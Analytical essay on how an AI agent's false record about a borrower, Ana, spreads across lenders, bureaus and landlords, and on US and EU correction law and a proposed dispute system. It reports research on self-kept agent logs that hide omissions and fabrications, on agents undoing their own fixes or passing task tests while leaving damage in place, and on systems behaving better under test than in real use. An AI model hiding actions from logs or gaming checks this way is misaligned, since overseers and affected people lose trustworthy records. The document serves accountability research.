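When nobody has recorded the links, an investigator has to reconstruct them. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* for teams of agents that search the web and write reports with citations. An AI judge compares a faulty sentence from the final report only with the material the last agent received. If that material doesn't support the sentence, or the agent lost the citations, the judge blames that agent. Otherwise, it moves back to the agent that supplied the material and repeats the test.

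In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. Yet only 31% of the orchestrator's sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 71% for the research agents that supplied it. Many of the research agents' mistakes never reached the report. The least accurate agent therefore may not cause the most errors in the final report.

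To check the judge, people classified 50 sentences, and the judge gave the same answer for 76% of them. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. When the judge traced passages back to earlier agents, people agreed with it in 75% of relevant cases. Tracing Ana's higher premium to the lender's field takes two steps. If each step had a 75% chance of being right, independently of the other, both would be right only about 56% of the time. Recording the link at each step would avoid the need to guess.

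The method also stops at the first error it finds. If the judge started from the landlord's summary, it would find that the landlord's agent had changed "has not responded" in the servicing note to "ignores creditor", attribute the error to that agent, and never reach the lender. Splitting the summary into single claims, as Xie and colleagues' tool does, would solve this because the judge could trace "ignores creditor" to the landlord's agent and the claim that the loan was delinquent to the lender.

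Researchers also disagree about what counts as the cause of a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In Ana's case, that is the lender's update in May. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. That is probably the landlord's refusal, much later, because until then the landlord's agent could have asked Ana about the loan. The first definition is more useful for correcting records because it identifies where the error began.

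Researchers score these methods on whether they name the right agent and whether they name the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, since one agent may act many times. Ana's lender used one agent to fill in the field, write the note and send it to the landlord. Someone who knew only that this agent was at fault might delete the note and leave the field in place.

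### How a claim becomes an official status

The most important step in Ana's case happened inside the lender, when its agent turned a remark in a chat into the status "joint borrower". *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but lose the step between them, so later readers take the status to mean more than it should.

Brandes proposes ten questions that a record of such a decision should answer. Some overlap with provenance, such as who made the claim, on what material, and who decided. The others ask why the matter was unsettled, which rule decided it, what status resulted and for how long, what the status does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, whether someone could repeat the decision, and where to challenge it. A good record of the lender's decision might have read:

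"Servicing agent listed Ana as joint borrower because of Daniel's message and an earlier loan. Contract not checked. Does not establish that she signed."

A bureau that received this along with the field would have had an obvious reason to question it.

Software can check the form of such a record but not its truth. Brandes took a record showing that reviewers had disagreed about a label and wrote a false version saying they were unanimous. It passed all four of his automatic checks, and the only way to expose it was to compare it with a record that the decision-maker hadn't written. He also wrote an honest record of a wrong decision. It passed too, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would find the mistake. A record of a bad decision can therefore still be good if it is true and detailed enough to show what went wrong.

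Required fields don't guarantee useful answers. Brandes examined 25 statements from an EU database in which online platforms give reasons for removing or restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts. None of the 25 included instructions for challenging the decision, although the law requires platforms to give the affected user this information in a separate statement. The sample is small, and an AI model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

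### When the log leaves something out

*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions for anyone auditing an AI agent, including whether the evidence can be trusted. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits show up. A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged, however.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. Suppose Ana's lender claims that its agent sent information about her to the bureau and nobody else, and its log shows only the May batch. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent the landlord its note and the log had left this out, so someone who reads only the log can't safely confirm the claim. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature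 would be valid in either case.

In an experiment cited by Zhao and colleagues, Dai and colleagues found the same weakness. The software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity, and the researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

Zhao and colleagues propose a second writer that the audited party doesn't control. For messages between institutions, the recipient is an obvious choice. If the landlord's log shows that the servicing note arrived, the lender's claim is false. One reliable outside record is enough to disprove the claim, but confirming it would take outside records that would have captured every message. The two logs must also be independent, because if the same vendor keeps both, one fault could remove the message from both.

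The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them.

### Links lost in summaries

Free text often loses the links that a graph needs. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 3.8% of passages copied from a single document, but in 62% of sentences from summaries that combined several. Many of AI-Q's mistakes were missing or incomplete citations. When the researchers gave the orchestrator the original passages instead of the research agents' notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so chance may explain part of the gain.

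The landlord's agent could avoid this problem by storing the servicing note word for word alongside its summary, with a link to the original. Asking the agent to name its sources afterwards is less reliable. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes links that software records as the agent works, links someone infers later, and links the agent declares itself. If the servicing agent wrote "source: loan contract", that would be only a declaration, and the agent might never have opened the contract. A provenance record should show how each link was made.

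### A new store of personal data

Full tracing would create a detailed record of Ana's life. It would list every landlord and insurer that had looked her up, with dates, and include Daniel's chat with the lender. If Daniel were abusive and got hold of it, he could find out where she was trying to live.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields needed to settle a claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long. Institutions could also avoid a central store if each kept only its own links. The lender would know it had sent a note to the landlord, but not that two other landlords could read the summary. This protects Ana's privacy, but it makes tracing slower and less reliable, because every institution along the way has to answer a request, and the trail ends at the first one that refuses or has deleted its records. Deleting links early causes a similar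 problem if the false record remains.

### The argument for a right to evidence

Even complete provenance does little for Ana if she can't see it, and the FCRA gives her no right to see what the lender checked. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people need a right to evidence as well as to an explanation. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 knows why they were refused, but can't check the inputs, compare their treatment with other people's, or test whether a correction would change the result.

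Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Of the 109 resolved cases in which the people affected had at least some access to evidence, 93% succeeded, compared with only one of the 11 without access. The quality of the organisation's explanation made little difference. All four cases with detailed explanations but no evidence failed.

These figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers tend to take cases they can already prove, and strong cases are more likely to win access. Stewart acknowledges both problems. The coding adds a third. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which partly measures how strong their case was.

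When Ana disputes the record, she can't tell from the word "verified" whether the lender read the contract, and an explanation from the lender would come from the party that made the mistake. If she could see the signature page, she could settle the question herself.

Stewart also proposes letting people rerun a decision with changed inputs, up to 50 times, on the same version of the system. Ana could run the landlord's agent 25 times with the loan in her file and 25 times without it. At the refusal rates from the earlier audit example, 90% with the loan and 15% without, she would expect about 22 or 23 refusals in the first set and about four in the second. That would be good evidence that the loan affected the decision, and the landlord wouldn't have to reveal how its software works. The test would not show that the loan was false, so she would still need the contract.

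Companies could object that applicants would use the tests to learn how to cheat, but the limit on attempts reduces that risk. A company could also cheat by making its system behave better in tests than in real decisions, as carmakers have done with emissions. Stewart therefore suggests that regulators make unannounced checks.

The contract would show that Ana never signed, but it also contains Daniel's financial details. The lender could verify Ana's identity and then show her the signature page with Daniel's details covered. If the lender can't produce a contract with her signature, Ana doesn't need to see anything else.

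## How a correction reaches copies and past decisions

Suppose that in mid-July the lender responds to Ana's dispute by opening the contract, sees that only Daniel signed it, and accepts that the loan isn't hers. By then the false claim is in five records and has affected two decisions, but the lender controls only two of the records. Undoing the error takes four separate acts, and the FCRA's rules on disputes and furnishers mainly cover the first two.

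| Act | In Ana's case | What those rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the source | The lender corrects its joint-borrower field and deletes its agent's note | Only that the lender stop reporting the error to bureaus |
| Fix the copies | Every bureau and database that lists the loan removes it | Bureaus must delete it, with some gaps; past recipients get a notice if Ana asks |
| Recompute derived records | The landlord rewrites its summary and the insurer recalculates her price band | Nothing |
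| Reopen decisions | The landlord reconsiders her application and the insurer refunds the extra premium | Nothing |

### What the lender and the bureaus must correct

Under the U.S. Code, a furnisher such as Ana's lender that finds a disputed item false, or can't verify it, must change, delete or permanently block it, but "for purposes of reporting to a consumer reporting agency only". The lender must therefore stop telling bureaus that Ana is a joint borrower, but these provisions don't require it to change the field in its own system or delete the note. If it complied by blocking the item in its monthly batch, its servicing agent would still read the false field and might repeat it to the next landlord who asks.

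If the lender's investigation finds the item inaccurate or incomplete, the lender must also tell every other nationwide bureau it sent the item to. The U.S. Code requires those bureaus to run an automated system for these reports. According to Cento Law, a law firm, a furnisher can use e-OSCAR to correct or delete an account even when no bureau has forwarded a dispute.

The lender's duty to tell the other bureaus has gaps. If the lender never replies, the first bureau must delete the loan, but no investigation has found it inaccurate, so the lender doesn't have to tell anyone else. If the first bureau deletes the loan within three business days, it doesn't have to forward Ana's dispute to the lender. The lender's duties to investigate and to tell the other bureaus begin only when it receives that forwarded notice, so the loan could stay in Ana's files at the other two bureaus.

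If Ana instead disputes the loan directly with the lender and the lender agrees with her, the lender must correct the record at every bureau it sent the error to, including specialised ones. This duty is broader, but only public officials can enforce it.

### Telling institutions that already have the record

The landlord and the insurer bought Ana's file in June, before the bureau deleted the item. If Ana asks, the bureau must notify the recipients she names that it has deleted the item. She can name any employer that received it in the previous two years and anyone else who received it in the previous six months. The bureau's letter about the outcome must mention this right.

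The six months are counted back from the deletion, so a slow dispute can keep the correction from reaching some recipients. If Ana's first dispute failed and she won only in January 2027, the June reports would be too old. Rebecca Sheppard's dispute had lasted nearly a year, according to ProPublica. As a partial remedy, Ana can add a statement to her file after a failed dispute and have the bureau send it to recent recipients.

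The notice reaches only institutions that received a credit report. The two landlords who read the shared database did not receive one, and the servicing agent's note never passed through a bureau. The tri-merge companies that serve mortgage lenders are exempt from notifying past recipients. These rules also do not require the landlord to do anything once the notice arrives.

In the EU, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data under the regulation to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organisation must also identify the recipients if the person asks. Ana's lender would therefore have to tell the landlord that the servicing note was wrong, without waiting for her to find out that the note existed.

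Recipients can also get an earlier warning under Article 19. A person who contests the accuracy of data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it, and the organisation must tell recipients about the restriction. But an organisation has to notify only the recipients it sent the data to itself. The lender would write to the first landlord, and the other two would find out only if that landlord told them. Article 19 also doesn't require anyone to reconsider a decision.

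### When a deleted debt comes back

A lender's next batch of data can restore an error that a credit bureau has already corrected. The U.S. Code therefore lets a bureau reinsert an item it deleted after a dispute only if the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate. The bureau must notify the consumer in writing within five business days of reinserting the item, name any furnisher involved and mention the right to add a statement. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing without this certification.

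The certificate may not mean much, because the text doesn't require the furnisher to look at new evidence. If the lender has left Ana's name in its joint-borrower field, its agent could read that field and certify the loan in good faith. These rules also mention only deleted information, so they don't clearly apply if a bureau changes a late payment to an on-time one and the next batch changes it back.

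The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, alleging that deleted debts could return under a new company's name. According to the amended complaint, Experian blocks a deleted account only if the original furnisher reports it again, so a company that buys the debt can report it as new. The CFPB says Experian could catch many of these cases by comparing the original creditor's name, the date of the first missed payment, and the recent and highest balances. It also alleges that Experian neither asks the new furnisher for a certificate nor tells the consumer that the account has returned.

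The CFPB also alleges that between February 2019 and February 2020, Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts instead of finishing its investigations within 30 days. Experian later processed the disputes and restored some of the information.

ProPublica reports that Experian has called the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The company filed its formal answer in November 2025. In January 2026 the court struck out some of its defences and kept others, according to the CFPB's case page, which lists no later ruling. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

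The statute's wording supports the CFPB on one point, because it restricts the return of "information" whether or not it comes from the same company. But the statute requires only "reasonable procedures", and a bureau could argue that looser matching would block real debts. For example, someone who stops paying two cards from the same bank in the same month has two separate debts with the same creditor and the same date.

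In Ana's case, the comparison would probably work. If the lender sells Daniel's loan in August, the buyer's entry will have a new company name and account number, and perhaps a higher balance because of interest. But the original creditor, the highest balance of $14,000 and the first missed payment in March should all match the deleted entry. The date is fairly stable because the law lets a debt buyer meet its duty to report when the debt first became late by repeating the lender's date. To make the comparison, the bureau has to keep some record of what it deleted.

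When a newly reported debt matches a deleted one, the bureau can hold it until the furnisher produces a contract instead of rejecting it automatically. Suppose 1,000 newly reported debts include 20 that the bureau has deleted before, and its software flags 18 of them along with 30 unrelated debts. Rejecting all 48 would hide 30 debts that may be real. Holding them would delay those 30 a little and still keep Ana's from appearing.

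### Recomputing records and reopening decisions

A bureau that calculates credit scores on request will leave the deleted loan out of Ana's next score, but her old score stays in the files of whoever bought it. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* describes a larger case, in which a three-week coding error in 2022 caused lenders to receive inaccurate scores. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action by the people affected. Fixing the code could correct later scores but could not change loan decisions that lenders had already made using inaccurate ones.

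Institutions also have to recompute records in the right order, which they can get from a provenance graph. Suppose the landlord's agent rewrites its summary as soon as the bureau deletes the loan, while the lender's note still lists Ana as a co-borrower who has not responded. The new summary will contain the same error with a more recent date. The lender has to correct the field and the note first, then the landlord can rewrite the summary, and running her application again is worthwhile only after that.

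Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. The insurer can recalculate Ana's premium and refund what she has overpaid since June. The landlord has probably rented the apartment to someone else, and evicting that tenant, who did nothing wrong, would be harmful. The landlord could still offer Ana the next vacancy, and can remove "application refused" from the shared database so that other landlords' agents don't count the refusal against her.

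Reopening every affected decision would be expensive, and many would have the same result. An institution could first rerun each decision without the false record and contact only the people whose result changes. If an agent made the decision, the institution could rerun it several times.

### How many of 20 copies get fixed

Suppose a source sends a false record to four holders, and each of them passes it to four more, which makes 4 + 16 = 20 copies. The source later corrects the record, and each link passes on the correction with probability 0.8. A copy one link away is fixed with probability 0.8, and a copy two links away with probability 0.8², so the expected number of fixed copies is

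4 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.8² = 3.2 + 10.24 = 13.44.

Suppose a source sends a record to four holders, each of them passes it to four more, and each of these 20 links independently has an 80% chance of relaying a later correction. On average, about 6.6 of the 20 copies stay false. These copies come in clusters, because if one of the first four holders misses the correction, its copy and the four below it all stay false. The chance that every copy is corrected is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. In a longer chain with the same odds, only about a third of the copies five links from the source would be corrected.

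Senders could improve these odds by waiting for an acknowledgement and trying again if none arrives. With up to three attempts, each link would succeed 99.2% of the time and about 19.7 of the 20 copies would be corrected. That assumes failures are random, like lost messages. If a landlord has no process for handling corrections, sending three letters will probably work no better than sending one.

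The alternative is a status register, a list showing whether a record is still asserted, in dispute or superseded. If every user checks the register before relying on the record, and the check works 95% of the time, about one use in 20 goes wrong, however far the copy is from the source. If corrections are passed along instead, and users read all 20 copies equally often, a third of uses would go wrong. Passing corrections along would match the register only if each link worked about 97% of the time.

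The register's advantage depends on every copy carrying an identifier that users can look up. Suppose each act of copying preserves the identifier 90% of the time. Two links away, 81% of copies still have it, and the check protects 0.81 × 0.95, or 77%, of uses. The failure rate at that distance rises from 5% to 23%, and it again grows with distance. The landlord's summary would be one of the failures because it doesn't identify the loan.

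### Notices, checks and expiry dates

A third method gives each copy an expiry date, after which the holder must fetch the record again or stop using the copy. To compare the resources each method uses, suppose a million records have 20 copies each, users read each copy twice a year, and sources correct 1% of the records.

| Method | Messages a year | Privacy cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
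| Send corrections to holders | 200,000 | Someone must keep a list of who received each record | A holder is missing from the list or ignores the notice |
| Check a register before each use | 40 million | The register learns who is looking up whom, and when | The register is down or wrong, or the copy has lost its identifier |
| Expire copies after 90 days | About 80 million | The source learns who still holds the record | The error survives until the copy expires; true records vanish if nobody renews them |

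Sending corrections takes by far the least work because it requires none for the 99% of records that nobody corrects. It is also the only one of the three methods that reliably reaches decisions already made. The landlord decided about Ana on 9 June and has no reason to look up her loan again, so a register could list the record as "superseded" for years without the landlord noticing.

Checking works better for future uses, especially by institutions that nobody knew had a copy. A user can reduce the privacy risk by downloading the whole list of superseded identifiers every night and searching it on its own system, so that the operator doesn't learn who applied for what. However, a correction made in the morning won't reach the user until the next day.

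Expiry needs the least cooperation, because an old copy stops being valid even if every message about it fails. But it is slow, and if copies last 90 days and corrections arrive at random times, a false copy stays valid for another 45 days on average. The delay can also build up as copies are passed along. If a second holder copies the record on day 89 and starts a new 90-day period, the error can last almost 180 days, so each copy has to keep the original date. Renewing a copy doesn't help if the source is still wrong, and it makes an old error look newly confirmed.

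Browser makers have faced the same choice. A certificate confirms a website's identity, and its issuer sometimes has to revoke it. Browsers could check with the issuer whether a certificate was still valid, but this showed the issuer which site someone was visiting, and many browsers loaded the site anyway if the issuer didn't respond. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down its service for these checks in 2025, citing privacy. It now publishes lists of revoked certificates and offers some certificates that expire after about six days. Short expiry suits certificates because software can renew them automatically. A lender can't recheck a contract as easily unless it has stored the contract in a form that software can read.

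For shared records, the sensible approach is to send corrections to everyone known to have used the record, check a register before serious decisions such as refusing someone a home, and rely on expiry dates for copies that nobody can trace. An agent's notes about a person's character suit a short expiry period, because there is often no document to check them against when they are due for renewal.

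### Whether agents act on corrections

An AI agent that is told about an error may still not correct it. The benchmark *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, November 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made without prompting in simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The researchers restored the situation just after each error and had an AI model, usually not the one that made the error, carry on from there. They tested 12 models with four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. The plan described what the action had changed and, where the researchers knew a way, how to undo it.

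Across all models, agents corrected about 2% of errors without help. Notifying them of the error or telling them its location barely changed that rate, but giving them a plan raised it to 11%. Even with a plan, fewer than half of the corrections were complete recoveries. A complete recovery also required the agent to finish the task without damaging anything else and, in customer-service tasks, to tell the customer about the error. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan.

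These rates are low partly because some errors had no known remedy. The researchers had demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could not determine whether the rest were fixable. On fixable errors in two of the three test environments, the best model completed 54% of recoveries when given a plan. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, several of them small, so the averages are weak evidence of how the strongest agents perform. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol did benefit from each extra piece of information, correcting 24% of errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan.

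Dokme and colleagues suggest that an agent can have the relevant information without using it to decide what to do next. If so, a notice that reads "the loan was not Ana's" may achieve little. A better notice would list, for the landlord's agent, the summary that relied on the loan, the decision that followed, and what the agent should now do about each.

Agents also undid some of their own corrections. Among runs with a repair plan, agents fixed the error in 168 and later reversed the fix in 18 of those. In a separate test, the benchmark's own software made the correction, and agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. This resembles reinsertion within a single task, so checking a record only once, just after the repair, is not enough.

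Finishing the task also does not show that an agent has repaired the damage. In simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. Some errors became impossible to fix. The researchers followed 30 runs step by step and could identify exactly when this happened for nine errors. In all nine, it happened as soon as the agent took the mistaken action. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end.

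The agents in *SecondChance* had the advantage of being able to read the full history that led to the error. The agent for Ana's landlord can see its own summary and the lender's note, but not how the lender's agent came to write that note.

### False facts in memory and summaries

Correcting a record doesn't change the notes that agents made from it for later tasks. Suppose the landlord's agent receives the correction in July and deletes "undisclosed delinquent loan, ignores creditor". But another landlord's agent had already read that line in June and saved "applicant tends to avoid creditors" in its own memory. That note mentions no loan, lender or date, so neither a search nor a register would connect it to the correction.

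Later summaries can remove even more. If the second agent condenses a month of notes into "Ana: not suitable", the conclusion remains after its only support is gone, and nobody can correct it by checking facts because the summary contains none.

Adding a correction next to the old note is unreliable. An agent that searches its memory for Ana may retrieve the old note without the correction, or retrieve both and fail to identify the newer one. The correction also has to repeat the false claim to deny it, so "Ana is not a borrower on the delinquent loan" could become "Ana: delinquent loan issue" the next time an agent shortens its notes.

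The false claim can then return to shared records. If the second agent writes "not suitable" to the landlords' database, the entry has new wording and a new source. A bureau can recognise a returning debt by its creditor, date and balance, but this entry has none of them. Training a model on old case notes can also preserve the error, because deleting the notes afterwards doesn't remove whatever the model learned from them.

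Companies can avoid much of this by having agents store a reference to the record instead of a description of it, and read the current version each time. When a record changes, they can also delete every summary based on it and have the agent write new ones from the corrected originals. They would still need to keep a restricted copy of what the agent read when it made its decision. Without that copy, Ana couldn't show that the landlord refused her in June because of a loan that no longer appears anywhere.

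## A dispute and correction system for AI agents, worked through one case

To get her apartment, Ana needs someone to tell her about the false record, check it and correct it everywhere before another tenant moves in. US credit reporting does some of this for ordinary debts, though slowly. It relies on five conditions: sources are identifiable, data comes in standard fields, a few hubs handle most of it, people can see their files, and a statute binds everyone involved. For AI agents run by known companies in one country, the first and last conditions mostly hold. Their data comes in standard fields only where someone insists on it, it usually doesn't pass through a few hubs, and people usually can't see their files.

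### Testing the comparison with credit reporting

How a dispute system works depends heavily on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by how much governance the organisations share. One organisation may control every agent, several may follow agreed rules, or agents may interact with unknown parties under no common rules.

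Organisations that know one another can link each agent to an accountable owner, but in open networks nobody can require this. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person with a hundred agents could make a single rumour look like a hundred reports. Users therefore need to ignore any record unless a named company is accountable for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register that ties each agent to a legal person, and points out that an organisation can refuse to deal with unregistered agents without waiting for others to do the same.

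Standard fields help because an empty one is easy to notice. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight in plain prose, and the agent guesses the departure airport and cabin class. When the chatbot uses a form instead, the agent sees those boxes are blank and asks for the details. A box labelled "contract checked" might have stopped the claim about Ana in the same way. But organisations can interpret the same field differently. If the lender used "joint borrower" for anyone who helps with payments, the bureau would still take it to mean someone who owes the debt. Claims that can count against a person therefore need both fixed fields and shared definitions.

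The lack of hubs is a bigger problem. A correction at three bureaus reaches most US lenders, but the lender's note about Ana went straight to the landlord. A marketplace operator can act as a hub for the agents that trade on it. Reid and colleagues say that open networks have no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. In place of a hub, these networks need a status register, backed by each sender's own list of recipients.

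People can ask a credit bureau for their file, but someone affected by an AI agent is often not its user and may not know the agent exists. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents. Thirty clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but few of the documents gave those people notice or a way to challenge what an agent had done. Ana can't ask for a file she has never heard of, so whoever uses the record has to tell her about it.

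Finally, a statute binds only companies that a court can reach. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with no establishment or assets in the EU, did not comply with fines under the EU's data protection law. A law can get around this by regulating those who use the records. If American landlords may not rely on records from a source that has refused the system's duties, a foreign source must accept those duties or lose its American customers.

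### Seven duties

A minimum system for agents would have these duties:

| Duty | Who owes it | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when a record counts against them | User | Ana never learns about the servicing note |
| Provide one place to file | Shared dispute office | A dispute with the bureau misses the landlords' database |
| Attach a dispute marker that travels with the record | Every holder | Others rely on the record while someone checks it |
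| Have someone other than the source check it | Dispute office | The lender's agent confirms its own entry |
| Name a company that is liable for the record | Source | Nobody pays for the first error |
| Recall false records | Source and every holder | Copies and summaries outlive the correction |
| Publish outcome figures | Dispute office | Each company defines success in its own way |

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) has a shorter list: channels people can reach, an impartial review, and remedies that fix the problem. That may be enough when one institution decides from its own records, but when records pass between institutions, the system also needs the marker and the recall.

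While a marker is in place, a user would have to wait up to 72 hours for the result or decide without the record. The user's software must enforce this, because an agent may ignore the marker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems for AI agents an old policy and its replacement. No system enforced the change in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid, one recorded this but hid it from the application, and others showed it to the application but returned the old policy anyway. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher, though one did so only with a non-default setting. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

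Shen and colleagues built a filter that removes invalid records before the agent reads them. It works when the label is visible or when two records plainly contradict each other. It would probably miss "ignores creditor" unless the landlord's copy carried the marker, since nothing else in the file contradicts that phrase.

The independent checker would need evidence other than the disputed record itself, and the power to overrule the source. The source would supply that evidence, but the checker would judge it. If the source had none, the record would be removed from the shared system, as US credit law already requires for items that nobody can verify.

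A company would be liable, never an agent. Blycha and colleagues report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, examined harm from AI in July 2026 and concluded that existing law can generally handle accidental harm. The Taskforce left open who is responsible when several AI systems each contribute. If the source were named in advance, Ana would know whom to claim against, and the lender could then seek a share from its software vendor.

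The dispute office should close a recall only after every holder reports the change and a test lookup no longer returns the false claim. Acknowledgements are not enough, because a sender can have every receipt it asked for while part of the system still acts on the old information. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, withdrew an agent's permission to use tools that eight gateways controlled. Two receivers were each supposed to pass the withdrawal to four gateways. Both confirmed that they had stored it, but a deliberate fault stopped one from forwarding it. In every run with the fault, 112 of 225 tool calls still took effect. When both receivers forwarded the withdrawal, none did. The 112 were the calls assigned to the cut-off gateways, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such faults happen.

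### Ana's case under the new system

The lender's agent still makes its mistake in May, and the bureau still loads it. The difference begins when the landlord refuses Ana. The deadlines here are illustrative.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 10:00 | Landlord | Refuses Ana and sends a notice that lists the bureau's entry, the servicing note and the lender's name |
| 9 June, 18:00 | Ana | Files one dispute, saying that she never signed for the loan |
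| 9 June, 18:05 | Dispute office | Marks the loan and every record derived from it as disputed, and asks the lender for the contract |
| 9 June, 18:10 | Landlord | Puts the refusal on hold |
| 11 June, 09:00 | Insurer | Sees the marker at renewal and keeps Ana's old price for now |
| 11 June, 18:00 | Lender | Sends the signature page just before its 48-hour deadline |
| 12 June, 10:00 | Dispute office | Matches the account number and date, finds only Daniel's signature and rules the record false |
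| 12 June, 12:00 | Lender | Corrects its joint-borrower field and deletes the note |
| 12 June, 14:00 | Bureau and landlord | Delete the entry and the summary; the landlord runs Ana's application again |
| 12 June, 17:00 | Dispute office | Runs test lookups, finds no trace of the claim and closes the recall |

Under the existing rules, the lender accepted Ana's dispute in mid-July, about five weeks after the refusal. Under this system, everyone finishes in three days, and the insurer never raises her price. If the landlord had rented the apartment to someone else before six o'clock on 9 June, Ana would still have lost it. She could then claim the cost from the lender, whose own contract would have revealed the error.

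*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) uses a similar deadline in an imagined dispute over a €340,000 payment that an AI agent had blocked, allegedly because of an outdated news record. A panel of three people has 72 hours and decides on the third day. Neither example shows that real reviewers could keep up that pace, particularly when a contract is on paper or a signature looks forged.

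### Removing one duty at a time

Without the new notice, Ana gets only the notice that credit law already requires. It leads her to the bureau's file but not to the servicing note, and her dispute arrives on 22 June. By then her premium has risen and the apartment is probably no longer available.

Without a single place to file, she has to write to the lender, the bureau and the landlord separately. They may reach different conclusions, and the landlord may not reply at all. Without the marker, the insurer raises her price on 11 June, a day before the ruling, and two more landlords can read the summary and refuse her. The insurer can refund the money, but those apartments may already be rented to someone else.

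Without the independent check, the system leaves her worse off than if she had never disputed the claim. The lender's agent confirms its own entry, and other users, who now see that the claim was upheld after a challenge, may trust it more than before.

If no company is liable, Ana probably still gets her correction, because a source that produces no evidence loses the record. But nobody compensates her, and the lender has little reason to check its other loans. Without recall, the lender's records are corrected, but "ignores creditor" stays in the landlords' database.

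Removing the published figures doesn't affect Ana, but it hurts later borrowers, because nobody outside the lender can see that its agent keeps adding false names or that the dispute office is missing its deadlines.

### A hub, contracts or a shared register

The same duties could sit inside three different arrangements:

| | Central hub | Contracts between institutions | Signed records with a status register |
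|---|---|---|---|
| Finding copies | The hub knows who received records through it | Each sender knows only its own recipients | Users look up each record's status |
| Privacy | The hub sees almost everything | Each institution sees its own exchanges | The register can hold statuses without any content |
| Main weakness | Direct messages bypass it | Corrections stop where the contracts stop | It fails if users don't look or copies lose their identifiers |

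A hub is the simplest option to regulate and gives Ana one obvious place to go. But it spreads its own matching errors to every user, and it can't correct a note it never received.

Contracts are quicker to set up than a statute. Reid and colleagues suggest clauses that define key terms, set out how to settle disputes, and require companies to report incidents to one another. A dispute clause prevents a deadlock in which each company insists that its own agent was right. But Ana hasn't signed these contracts and usually couldn't enforce them. Linking every pair of 1,000 institutions would also take 499,500 separate agreements. A common rulebook that each institution signs once would avoid that.

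*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) examined signed shared records through the case of an airline booking disrupted passengers into three competing hotels. The study used the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Each message is signed, and each reply points to the exact version it answers, so nobody can later attach an acceptance to different terms. However, deleting a message doesn't remove copies others have already received. Each hotel also had to keep its prices from its rivals, so it could see only its own exchange with the airline. The shared record therefore became three private ones, and only the airline could see all three. The study found no proven advantage over private exchanges with equally good records.

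Ana's institutions would have the same difficulty, since the insurer has no legitimate reason to read her rental application. They can still share a record's status without sharing its content. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024) does this with a list of ones and zeros in which each credential has a numbered place. A one can mean "revoked" or, in a separate list, "suspended", which would suit a disputed record. The smallest allowed list has 131,072 places and is 16 kilobytes, so an institution can practically download the whole list to protect privacy. A list covering the 1.3 billion accounts that furnishers update each month at a large US bureau would be about 163 megabytes before compression. Two lists, one for disputed records and one for withdrawn records, would total about 325 megabytes.

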